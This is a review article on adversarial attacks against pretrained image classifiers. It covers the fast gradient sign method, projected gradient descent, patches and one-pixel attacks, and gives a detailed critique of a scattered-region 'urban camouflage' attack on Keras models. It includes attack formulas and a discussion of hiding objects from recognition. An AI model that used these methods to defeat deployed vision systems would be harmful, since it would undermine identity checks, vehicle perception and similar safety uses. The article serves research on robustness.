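# The robustness of widely used image classifiers and object detectors as a security concern for deployed systems

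## Pretrained vision models and how they are attacked

Image classifiers and object detectors are machine-learning models that recognise what a picture shows. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists identity checks, the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and medical image analysis among the security-sensitive uses of these models. A model is robust if its output stays correct when a picture changes in ways that leave the subject recognisable to a person. Robustness becomes a security concern when someone can gain by making such changes on purpose. Many developers start from a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large dataset and published, so a weakness in that model can reappear in the products that contain it.

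### What the models output

A photograph reaches a model as a grid of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with three colour values per pixel, the grid holds 150,528 of them. A classifier computes from these numbers one raw score for each label on its list, and a function called softmax then converts the scores into confidences:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$, $p_i$ is the confidence in that label, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and the sum in the denominator runs over every label on the list. Each confidence lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. In an example from the documentation of Keras, a widely used neural network library, the classifier ResNet50 is given a photograph of an elephant and returns "Indian elephant" at 0.827, "tusker" at 0.112 and "African elephant" at 0.061. The raw scores for the first two labels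 differ by only about 2, but the exponential makes the first confidence about seven times the second.

A classifier's confidence in a label is easily mistaken for the probability that the label is correct. Softmax gives the labels on the classifier's list scores that add up to 1, whatever the picture contains. A photograph of something not on the list therefore still gets a top label, sometimes with high confidence, and an attacked image can also get a wrong label with high confidence.

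A detector's output is more detailed than a classifier's. In the annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the classification task is to name the kinds of object in a picture. The detection task is to draw a labelled box around every instance of every target category, and the scoring penalises both missed objects and spurious boxes. Most detectors also attach a confidence to each box. A detector's backbone, which turns pixels into features (numerical summaries of edges, textures and shapes), often comes from a pretrained classifier. Gupta and Passerone list ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 as image encoders for DETR, a detector from 2020, and both began as classifiers.

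### ImageNet

Most standard pretrained classifiers got their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from training on ImageNet. By August 2014, the full collection held 14,197,122 labelled images under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Accuracy "on ImageNet", however, usually refers to accuracy on the smaller competition set. According to the ImageNet website, this set has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images and exactly 50 validation images, according to ImageNet's competition notes, so a test on ten classes can use at most 500 validation images.

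The organisers collected the photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to check them. They gave each picture one correct label and chose the classes so that none contains another. Some classes are still very similar, such as the three for elephants. In attack results, a change from "Indian elephant" to "African elephant" therefore counts as an error just as a change to "toaster" would, though the practical harm may be quite different.

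The competition keeps its test labels hidden, and the validation images have become the standard public benchmark. Keras reports its models' top-1 and top-5 accuracy on these images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is ranked first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the first five.

### From a downloaded model to a product

The Keras catalogue offers several dozen such classifiers, and Keras downloads the weights automatically when a developer requests a model by name. MobileNetV2, which suits phones and small cameras, takes up 14 megabytes, has 3.5 million parameters and reaches 71.3% top-1 accuracy. The older VGG16 reaches the same accuracy with 138.4 million parameters. A developer can turn a downloaded model like these into a product in three ways.

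The simplest is to use the model unchanged, which works if the product's categories are among the 1,000 that the model already has.

If they are not, the developer can keep the backbone and train a new last layer. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide for Keras users, does this with Xception, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. It removes the model's final layer, freezes everything else so that training cannot alter it, and adds one new layer that tells cats from dogs. Only 2,049 of the model's 20.9 million parameters then need training. After two passes through 9,305 pictures, the new classifier reached about 97% accuracy on images held back for checking. The method is popular because it needs so little training. For the same reason, more than 99.99% of the finished model's parameters are identical to those in a file that anyone can download.

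In fine-tuning, the developer trains the new layer, then unfreezes part or all of the backbone and continues training at a very low learning rate. The low rate keeps each change to the weights small. According to the guide, large changes would destroy the pretrained features. The fine-tuned model therefore differs from the public one, although it started from the same weights.

The three ways of using a pretrained model leave an attacker with different amounts to guess. If the model is unchanged, an attacker who can identify it has nothing left to guess. A new last layer hides only the end of the computation. Fine-tuning hides the exact weights throughout the model, but a closely related model remains public. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pretrained models. How much weakness an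 adapted model inherits is a separate question that has to be tested empirically. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) raised the possibility that adapted versions of one model would all fail in the same way, and asked for research into how far this happens. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a whole field builds on one or two models and their quirks cause failures everywhere at once.

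### Two meanings of "foundational"

Writers on this subject use "foundational" for two rather different kinds of model. *The race to robustness* (Farlow, Garratt and colleagues, 2023) applies it to small standard classifiers such as MobileNetV2, meaning that other software depends on them. The paper studies an attack that perturbs a few small regions of an image. Bommasani and colleagues had earlier used "foundation model" in a narrower sense, for a model trained on broad data, generally without hand-made labels, that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

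Vision foundation models are the members of that second family that process images. Two of the best known are CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures paired with text, so that a picture and its description end up near each other in a shared numerical space. It can then classify a new picture without further training by comparing it with a written list of labels. DINOv2 learns from images alone. Other systems use these models as components. For example, LLaVA, an assistant that can discuss pictures, uses CLIP's image encoder.

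The term "pretrained model" covers both small ImageNet classifiers and models like CLIP. The two families overlap, since one version of CLIP uses a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, but they are trained very differently and usually differ in size. A measurement on MobileNetV2 is therefore evidence about small ImageNet classifiers, and conclusions about CLIP require separate tests.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

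A perturbation is a change that someone makes to an image in order to alter a model's output. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the list of changes to its numbers, the model receives $x + \delta$. The attacker would like a wrong answer, and in most research also has to respect a perturbation budget, a cap on how much may change. The usual budget limits every colour value separately:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

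The symbol on the left is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one colour value in the image, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the cap on that change. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the attacker can raise or lower each of the 150,528 values by up to four steps, which is hard to notice by eye. Some studies limit the total size of the change instead, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the others stay the same.

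An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that the attacker pastes into an image, or prints and places in the scene. It is confined to one area but can use any colours there. Gupta and Passerone cite surveys that rank printed patches and stickers among the most common physical attacks on vision models. Because people can see the patch, the attacker needs it to look harmless or to have no human watching.

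Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to each input value. NIST's definition also assumes that the attacker knows the training data. NIST acknowledges that these are very strong assumptions and justifies them as a test against the worst case. They are more realistic for a product that runs a published model unchanged, because the attacker can download the same weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and can at most submit images and read the model's answers. NIST uses the term grey-box for attacks between these two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker who lacks access to the target model often prepares the perturbation on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect, and hopes that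 it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Deliberately misleading inputs predate modern image recognition. NIST traces early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. For image-classifying neural networks, this research began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method the same year. Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label they had chosen. With changes that were hard to see, they made AlexNet, then a leading classifier, label a range of ordinary photographs "ostrich". Some of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with other designs or other training images. *Explaining and Harnessing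 Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow search with a single step. The subject remains open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines how widespread the weakness is.

The one-step recipe is the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

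In this formula, $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the perturbed image, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value in the image increases. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every colour value with a positive entry goes up by $\varepsilon$ and every value with a negative entry goes down by $\varepsilon$. To push the model towards a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

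In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. That result covers a single picture, and their systematic tests used small images and larger values of $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the brightness range, one network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People could still read those digits easily.

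Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the method's inventors designed it for speed and did not mean it to find the best perturbation. One large step assumes that the gradient at the original image stays a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

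$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, so $x+S$ contains every permitted image. $\Pi$ is projection, which moves any colour value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, $\alpha = 1/255$ and ten steps, a colour value could change by up to ten levels, but projection limits the change to four. Attackers usually run the procedure several times from random starting points inside the budget and keep the most damaging result.

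Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that both methods are attempts to solve the same problem, finding the permitted $\delta$ that makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible. No known method solves it exactly for a large network in reasonable time. To see how close PGD comes, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, and they acknowledge that there may be isolated perturbations with higher loss that PGD never finds. So when PGD fails to change a model's answer, a stronger attack may still succeed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn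 in *RobustBench* that errors in testing often make models look more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless describes PGD as the standard attack for evaluating defences.

### Attack and ordinary corruption

Images also degrade without an attacker when lenses blur, fog lowers contrast, or cheap sensors add noise. Researchers test how well models handle such changes with collections such as ImageNet-C, in which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 75 variants of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet pictures. These distortions are chosen without regard to a model's weaknesses, whereas an attacker searches for the worst change available.

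Image classifiers can be far more vulnerable to adversarial changes than to random corruption. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Sutton, Higham and colleagues report that small adversarial changes caused most images to be misclassified, while random changes ten times larger mostly left the classification unchanged. Reliable performance through a winter of fog is therefore good evidence that a system can handle fog, but very little evidence that it can withstand an attack. Blur from a dirty lens is corruption, but the same blur is an attack if someone applies it to evade a filter, so the image's appearance alone can't distinguish the two.

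### Measuring the damage

Studies report the effect of an attack in several ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 200 of those 800. The attack success rate is the share of correctly labeled images that the attack causes the model to mislabel, here 200 out of 800, or 25%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly under attack, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

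Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank models differently. A second classifier that starts with only 700 correct answers and loses 105 of them has a lower attack success rate than the first model, 15%, but its robust accuracy is slightly worse, at 59.5%. An operator who wants to know how often a system will be right under attack needs robust accuracy, because attack success rate measures only the effect of the attack.

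Farlow and colleagues report their results as a confidence drop, which is the fall, in percentage points, in the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This measure captures damage that the other two miss, but it does not show whether any answer changed. If the elephant in the Keras example lost 30 points, from 82.7% to 52.7%, "Indian elephant" would still rank first, because all the other labels together would total only 47.3%. The same drop in an image that started at 45% would leave the correct label at 15%, very likely behind another label. Converting an average confidence drop into an attack success rate therefore requires the figures for the individual images.

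## An attack that perturbs a few small regions of an image

The gradient attacks described so far can change every pixel in an image. In *The race to robustness*, Farlow and three colleagues at the University of New South Wales Canberra tested what an attacker can achieve by changing only a few small circular regions. They named the method Distributed Adversarial Regions (DAR). Farlow was a doctoral student who had earlier worked on cyber security and national security for the Australian government, according to co-author Timothy Lynar's website.

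The team's intended application is "urban camouflage", which means hiding an object in a city from image recognition. Classifiers also use the background of an image, so the circles need not lie on the object. In principle, somebody could hide a vehicle by changing the wall behind it.

### How the attack works

The attack starts by searching for the places in an image that most influence the model's output. The search follows the method in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). That program begins with 400 random guesses, each giving the position of one pixel and a new colour for it. For ImageNet pictures, it tries every guess on the model and records the model's confidence in the correct label. It then produces 400 new guesses by mixing the positions and colours of old ones, and a new guess replaces the old one it competes with if it lowers that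 confidence further. The program stops after at most 100 rounds and uses the best remaining guess. It needs the model's confidences but not its gradients.

Searching for a pixel to change can fool a classifier much more often than changing pixels at random. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues used a search to change the label that the network VGG16 gave to 63.5% of images, compared with 15.6% for random changes. For another network the figures were 68.7% and 49.7%, so how much searching helps depends heavily on the model. Changing one pixel has less effect in a larger image. Against AlexNet, the attack succeeded on only 16% of 150 ImageNet images and took an average of 25,600 trials per image.

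The scattered-region attack changes more than one pixel at each location. Farlow and colleagues tried one to four circles, each 2 to 18 pixels in size. If these sizes are diameters, the smallest circle covers about three pixels, and four of the largest cover about 1,020, or 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

The attacker then fills the circles, either with random noise or with a pattern computed by projected gradient descent and combined with smoothing and colour filters. Confining a gradient attack to part of an image takes one extra multiplication in the usual formula:

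$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, M \odot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The mask $M$ is a grid that holds 1 inside the chosen regions and 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two grids, so pixels outside the regions don't change. Smoothing then averages neighbouring pixels, which softens the speckled look of a gradient pattern.

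Farlow's team took the gradients from MobileNetV2, to which they had full access. They treated NASNetMobile and DenseNet169 as black-box targets, so any effect on those two depended on the attack transferring from MobileNetV2. Keras publishes all three models and lists them as follows.

| Model | Role in the study | Parameters | File size | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | source of the gradients | 3.5 million | 14 MB | 71.3% |
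| NASNetMobile | black-box target | 5.3 million | 23 MB | 74.4% |
| DenseNet169 | black-box target | 14.3 million | 57 MB | 76.2% |

### The reported results

The test images came from ImageNet and showed cars, tanks, ships and animals. Farlow and colleagues say the test covered "over 500 image permutations". Gradient-based patterns in the circles lowered the models' confidence in the correct label by an average of 40.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 23.8, while random noise lowered it by 21.1 points. On average, the effect of perturbing the circles was within 18.1% of the effect of perturbing the whole image.

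Even noise, which needs no gradients, caused about half of the average drop, although the search for good places to put it still required a model. Some of the damage may come from disturbing the most informative parts of the picture, whatever the attacker puts there.

The noise result does not show how well universal perturbations would work, although the paper describes them as random noise. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines a universal perturbation as a single pattern that changes a model's answer on most images, and presents an algorithm that computes it from the model. The algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks the result back to the permitted size. For the classifier CaffeNet, a universal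 perturbation changed the labels of 85% of ImageNet validation images, while random patterns of the same total size changed 10%. Circles filled with a universal pattern might therefore be far more effective than circles filled with noise.

### Why the attack is simple on purpose

More sophisticated attacks existed well before 2023. Farlow and colleagues kept theirs simple because they wanted to show that an adversary with "very little skill" could attack models that may already be in production. On this view, an attack that required clever optimisation would have weakened the argument, since a company could reply that few people could carry it out.

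They compare their attack with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Such attacks require little expertise and don't give the attacker control over the site. The scattered-region attack similarly lowers confidence in the correct label without steering the model towards a particular wrong one.

The comparison fits less well in other ways. A website's operator soon learns that the site is down, but low confidence on one picture may go unnoticed. Flooding a site also requires no knowledge of its software, whereas the gradient version of this attack requires a model that resembles the target. The noise version fits the comparison better but is the weaker of the two attacks.

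### Classifiers, labels and confidence

The abstract of *The race to robustness* refers to "foundational object detection models", but all three models are classifiers. Detectors that use such a classifier as their backbone could share the weakness, but the experiments include no detector.

The choice of measure matters more, because an attack can lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label without changing its output, as in the elephant example. Once that confidence falls below 50%, whether another label overtakes the correct one depends on how the remaining confidence is spread over the other 999 labels. In the successful one-pixel attacks on AlexNet, the wrong label that the classifier chose had an average confidence of 22.9%, which would be too low to overtake a correct label at 30%.

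Very different attacks can also produce the same average. Suppose that every image starts at 95%. If each loses exactly 40.4 points, the correct label keeps 54.6%, so the attack changes no labels. If about 43% of the images lose all their confidence and the rest lose none, the average drop is still 40.4 points, but the attack success rate is 43%. The standard deviation is zero in the first case and about 47 points in the second. The reported 23.8 is about halfway between them, assuming that Farlow's team calculated it over individual images. Some labels very probably changed, but how many can't be determined from the averages.

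In an earlier study, *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels near a corner of a 299-by-299 image, also about 2% of the picture, with noise. They had full access to the target model, Inception V3, and at first let the noise take values that no real image file can hold. The model then gave a wrong label in 98% of trials. In a harder test, they used only ordinary colours and required each square to work on images not used to design it. The squares still caused a wrong label in 78.9% of cases.

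Success in that harder test varied greatly with the subject and the target label. The attack got pictures of minivans classified as baseballs 98% of the time, but as monitors only 9% of the time. For pictures of hatchets, success was low with nearly every target label. An average over cars, tanks, ships and animals could therefore be quite different with other classes or other pictures.

### Numbers that do not agree

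Several figures in *The race to robustness* conflict with each other or with published data. The drops in its results table average about 43.9 points, but the text gives 40.4. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of 23.8 and does not change the general finding.

In a second discrepancy, the text gives 46.1% as the reduction in MobileNetV2's confidence, but the table gives it as the model's mean remaining confidence under attack. Both can be correct only if the model's average confidence was 92.2% before the attack. The text may have reported the remaining confidence as the reduction by mistake, but the paper does not resolve this. If the reduction was 46.1 points, MobileNetV2, which supplied the gradients, lost only slightly more confidence than the overall average of 40.4 points. That would mean the perturbations transferred to the other two models with little loss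 of strength. The figure does not support this conclusion if 46.1% is the remaining confidence.

The paper also gives the models' parameter counts as 3.5, 14 and 23 million. MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million parameters and DenseNet169 has 14.3 million, but none of the three models has 23 million. NASNetMobile's file is 23 megabytes and MobileNetV2's is 14, so the error may come from reading the wrong column of the Keras table. It doesn't affect the attack, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether larger models resist better, because NASNetMobile is much closer in size to MobileNetV2 than the stated figures suggest.

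The paper also does not state how many different images were used. If "permutations" counts every combination of circle size and number of circles separately, each image appears about twenty times, and the 500 permutations come from only about 25 images. This is an inference from the design. With 25 images, there would be roughly six for each of the four kinds of subject, and the sampling error would be much larger than with 500 independent images.

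If the average covers every combination of settings, it includes the smallest circles, which an attacker has no reason to choose. An attacker who tried all the settings on a picture and kept the most damaging would do better than the average of 40.4 points. The average can therefore understate the threat from such an attacker, and the small sample makes it imprecise.

### More regions sometimes do less

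With circles of 14 pixels, adding a second circle increased the damage, but adding a third and a fourth reduced it. The drop was 60.4 points for one region, 68.4 for two, 52.5 for three and 34.5 for four.

This pattern is hard to explain as a property of the models. An attacker who may change four regions can always leave two unchanged, so the best attack with four regions is at least as damaging as the best attack with any two of them. A decline means that the method did not find the best attack. The search may have chosen worse places when it had to find four at once, or gradient descent may have stopped too early. The filters could also have spoiled part of the computed perturbation. If there were only about 25 pictures, the decline could also be due to chance.

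For the same reason, the peak at two regions is weak evidence that two is the best number. Farlow and colleagues looked for the optimal size, number and filling of the regions, and compared about twenty combinations of size and number. One combination would have the largest measured effect even if the true differences were slight. The results for 14-pixel circles do show that a single small region can lower confidence by 60 points on average.

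### How strong is the change inside the circles?

The size of a perturbation depends on both its area and how far it moves each colour value. The paper states a budget of 2/255 for projected gradient descent on the whole image, but doesn't state one for the inside of the circles.

The comparison with whole-image attacks is hard to judge without that number. If the circles had the same limit of two steps, they would be nearly invisible, and coming within 18.1% of a whole-image attack would be remarkable. If the two attacks instead had the same total size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, four circles covering 2% of the image could change every colour value inside them by about 14 steps. With no limit, the circles could contain any colours and would amount to small visible patches.

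Other experiments suggest that a regional attack is much harder under a tight limit on the size of the changes. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) attacked InceptionV3 on 50 ImageNet images and confined the changes to a central region of varying size. Projected gradient descent with a small fixed limit fooled the model on every image when it could change the whole picture or three-quarters of it. Its success rate fell to 84% with half of the pixels and to 36% with a quarter. With a quarter, it also needed about 24 times as many steps. The success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which penalises large changes without forbidding them, fell less, from 82% on the whole picture to 72% on a quarter.

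A quarter of an image is about twelve times the area of the largest four circles that Farlow's team tried. An average drop of 40 points in confidence would be surprising if the changes inside those circles had been kept to a similarly tight limit, so the changes were probably larger. This evidence is indirect because lowering confidence is easier than causing a wrong label, and because the team's search may have found more sensitive places than a fixed central region contains.

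Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples*, measured the trade-off between a perturbation's area and its strength. They computed perturbations on one classifier, kept those that also fooled another, and then repeated the attack with a mask that limited it to part of the image. For perturbations computed on ResNet-50 that also fooled VGG-16, the largest change to any colour value averaged 2% of the full range when the attack could use the whole image. This average rose to 6% for a central square holding about 17% of the pixels, 11% for a frame of similar area around the edge, and 8% for pixels scattered at random.

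Those figures support the idea behind the location search, since changing the same number of pixels had more effect in some places than in others. They also show that an attacker who alters only a small area has to alter it more strongly, which makes the change there easier to see. So an attack that leaves 98% of a picture untouched is not necessarily harder to notice than one that alters all of it slightly.

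### What was new, and what was left untested

Work before 2023 had already shown that an attacker can leave the main object alone. Karmon's squares sat in the corners of the picture to avoid it, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) describes patterns in natural styles that work even when the attacker hides them in the background. One-pixel attacks had shown how to search for sensitive places, and Ozbulak's team had confined ordinary gradient attacks with a simple mask. *The race to robustness* adds the combination of several small, separate regions with a location search, and the argument that such modest methods are enough to fool models that anyone can download.

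Although the paper's title refers to urban camouflage, its experiments used only image files, and physical tests were left to future work. An attacker editing a file can set each pixel exactly, and an attack can depend on that precision. When Karmon and colleagues took a square designed for one picture and one position and moved it by a single pixel, the model returned to the original label with high confidence. Squares they designed on many pictures and positions at once worked elsewhere in the image, but still only against one model. An attacker who paints a circle in a street can't count on it appearing at the intended pixel in a camera's image.

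A region that is small in an image can be large in the physical scene. If a camera's view is 10 metres wide at the distance of the object, a circle 18 pixels across in a 224-pixel image corresponds to a disc about 80 centimetres wide. Four such discs on a wall might pass for decoration, but an attacker would have to put them there, and they would have to work from more than one angle.

The study shows that a published classifier is fragile, which requires only some ordinary pictures on which small regional changes cause a large loss of confidence. Farlow's team found such pictures with a simple method on a model that anyone can download. The conflicting averages and small number of images do not undermine this finding, but the evidence on the size of the weakness is much weaker. A developer cannot use the 40.4% figure to estimate how often a product would give a wrong answer, because it measures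 lost confidence instead of wrong labels, probably rests on a few dozen pictures, and applies to changes of unknown strength.

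## Why small changes alter a model's answer

Researchers have proposed several causes for the fragility of image classifiers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus. The causes are partly compatible, so more than one may affect the same model.

### Many small effects add up

The simplest explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that a model computes a score as a weighted sum of the values in an image. If $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ the image and $\eta$ the perturbation, the new score is

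$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

To raise a linear model's score as much as possible, an attacker takes a fast gradient sign step, which moves each input value up by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is positive and down by $\varepsilon$ if its weight is negative. With $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that $n$ can be very large, so the score can rise a lot even when $\varepsilon$ is too small to see.

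An example with made-up weights shows the scale. The score margin is the raw score of the correct label minus that of its closest rival, and the answer changes when the margin falls below zero. Suppose that moving one colour value across its full range, from 0 to 1, shifts the margin by 0.001 on average. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by 2/255 in the worst direction then shifts it by

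$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 1.18$$

In the Keras example, "Indian elephant" led "tusker" by a margin of about 2, so it would remain the top label under this attack. At 4/255, the shift would be 2.36, enough to make "tusker" the top label.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because the individual changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, raising or lowering each value by 2/255 at random typically shifts the margin by about 0.003, nearly 400 times less than the attack does. Training with random noise also gives little protection against the attack. Goodfellow's team trained networks on handwritten digits with noise as strong as the attack, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about as many as a network trained without noise.

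The same arithmetic shows why small regions are harder to attack. A circle 18 pixels wide holds about 763 colour values. If each could move across its full range, the margin would shift by 0.76. This is an overestimate, since a mid-grey value can move only half the range in either direction. If each change were limited to 2/255, the shift would be 0.006. To match the whole-image attack under the same limit, the values inside the circle would have to be almost 200 times as influential as the average value. An attack on a small region therefore needs large changes or an unusually sensitive place, which is why the 2023 scattered-region attack began with a search for such places.

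The argument is exact for a model that is only a weighted sum. Goodfellow's team trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks also contain non-linear steps, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. When the team pushed a digit further along the attack direction, the network's raw scores changed in nearly straight segments. By contrast, a radial basis function network, which gives high scores only near patterns it has learned, had a 55.4% error rate under attack, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%. Such networks cope badly with ordinary variation between pictures, so they are not a practical replacement.

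The linear explanation may be incomplete for two reasons. If networks were truly linear within the range of allowed changes, one large step would work as well as many small ones, but Salvatore and colleagues note that projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, is the stronger attack. The argument also assumes that the average weight stays the same as images get larger. A model with four times as many inputs might have weights a quarter of the size, which would leave the total shift unchanged. The argument explains how imperceptible changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that allow this.

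### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Separately trained networks evidently share a weakness to small changes, so the accidental quirks of each network are probably not the main cause. If they were, averaging several networks should cancel most of the quirks. Goodfellow's team tested this with twelve networks that differed only in their random starting conditions and other random choices during training. Perturbations computed against just one of the twelve still gave the averaged model an error rate of 87.9%.

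Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the shared weakness to the training data. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

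$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and $\inf$ gives the value under the worst perturbation. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. An example would be a faint, fine-grained pattern that happens to be more common in photographs of cats. Ordinary training does not distinguish such a pattern from a pair of ears, because both help predict the label.

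To test whether these features exist, the team built a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels. For each training picture, they chose a new label, added a small perturbation that made an existing classifier give that label, and stored the altered picture under it. A photograph of a dog might go into the new set as "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

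| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule, every dog in the training set might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The trained classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

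This explanation also accounts for transfer, since models trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures perturbed against a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Other researchers soon qualified the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because its robust features point to the wrong label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from flaws in a particular classifier, not from features of the data. These examples do not transfer to other models,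 and a new model cannot learn the task from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to cause vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raised a later challenge that bears on foundation models, many of which learn without hand-made labels. It extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained with labels, and tested whether other kinds of training could use them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures, training with labels on non-robust features alone kept 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with the original pictures. A diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures, kept only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

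Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. DINOv2 may therefore depend on different patterns from an ImageNet classifier, but that would not make it safe. In their experiments, encoders trained without labels on robust features alone were still largely vulnerable to strong attacks, so removing non-robust features from the data is not a complete defense.

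### Texture and background

Some cues that models use are visible to people, but people give them less weight. A classifier may recognise a ship partly by the turbulent water around it, since most photographs of ships contain water. This raises accuracy on ordinary photographs, but may make a ship in dry dock harder to recognise.

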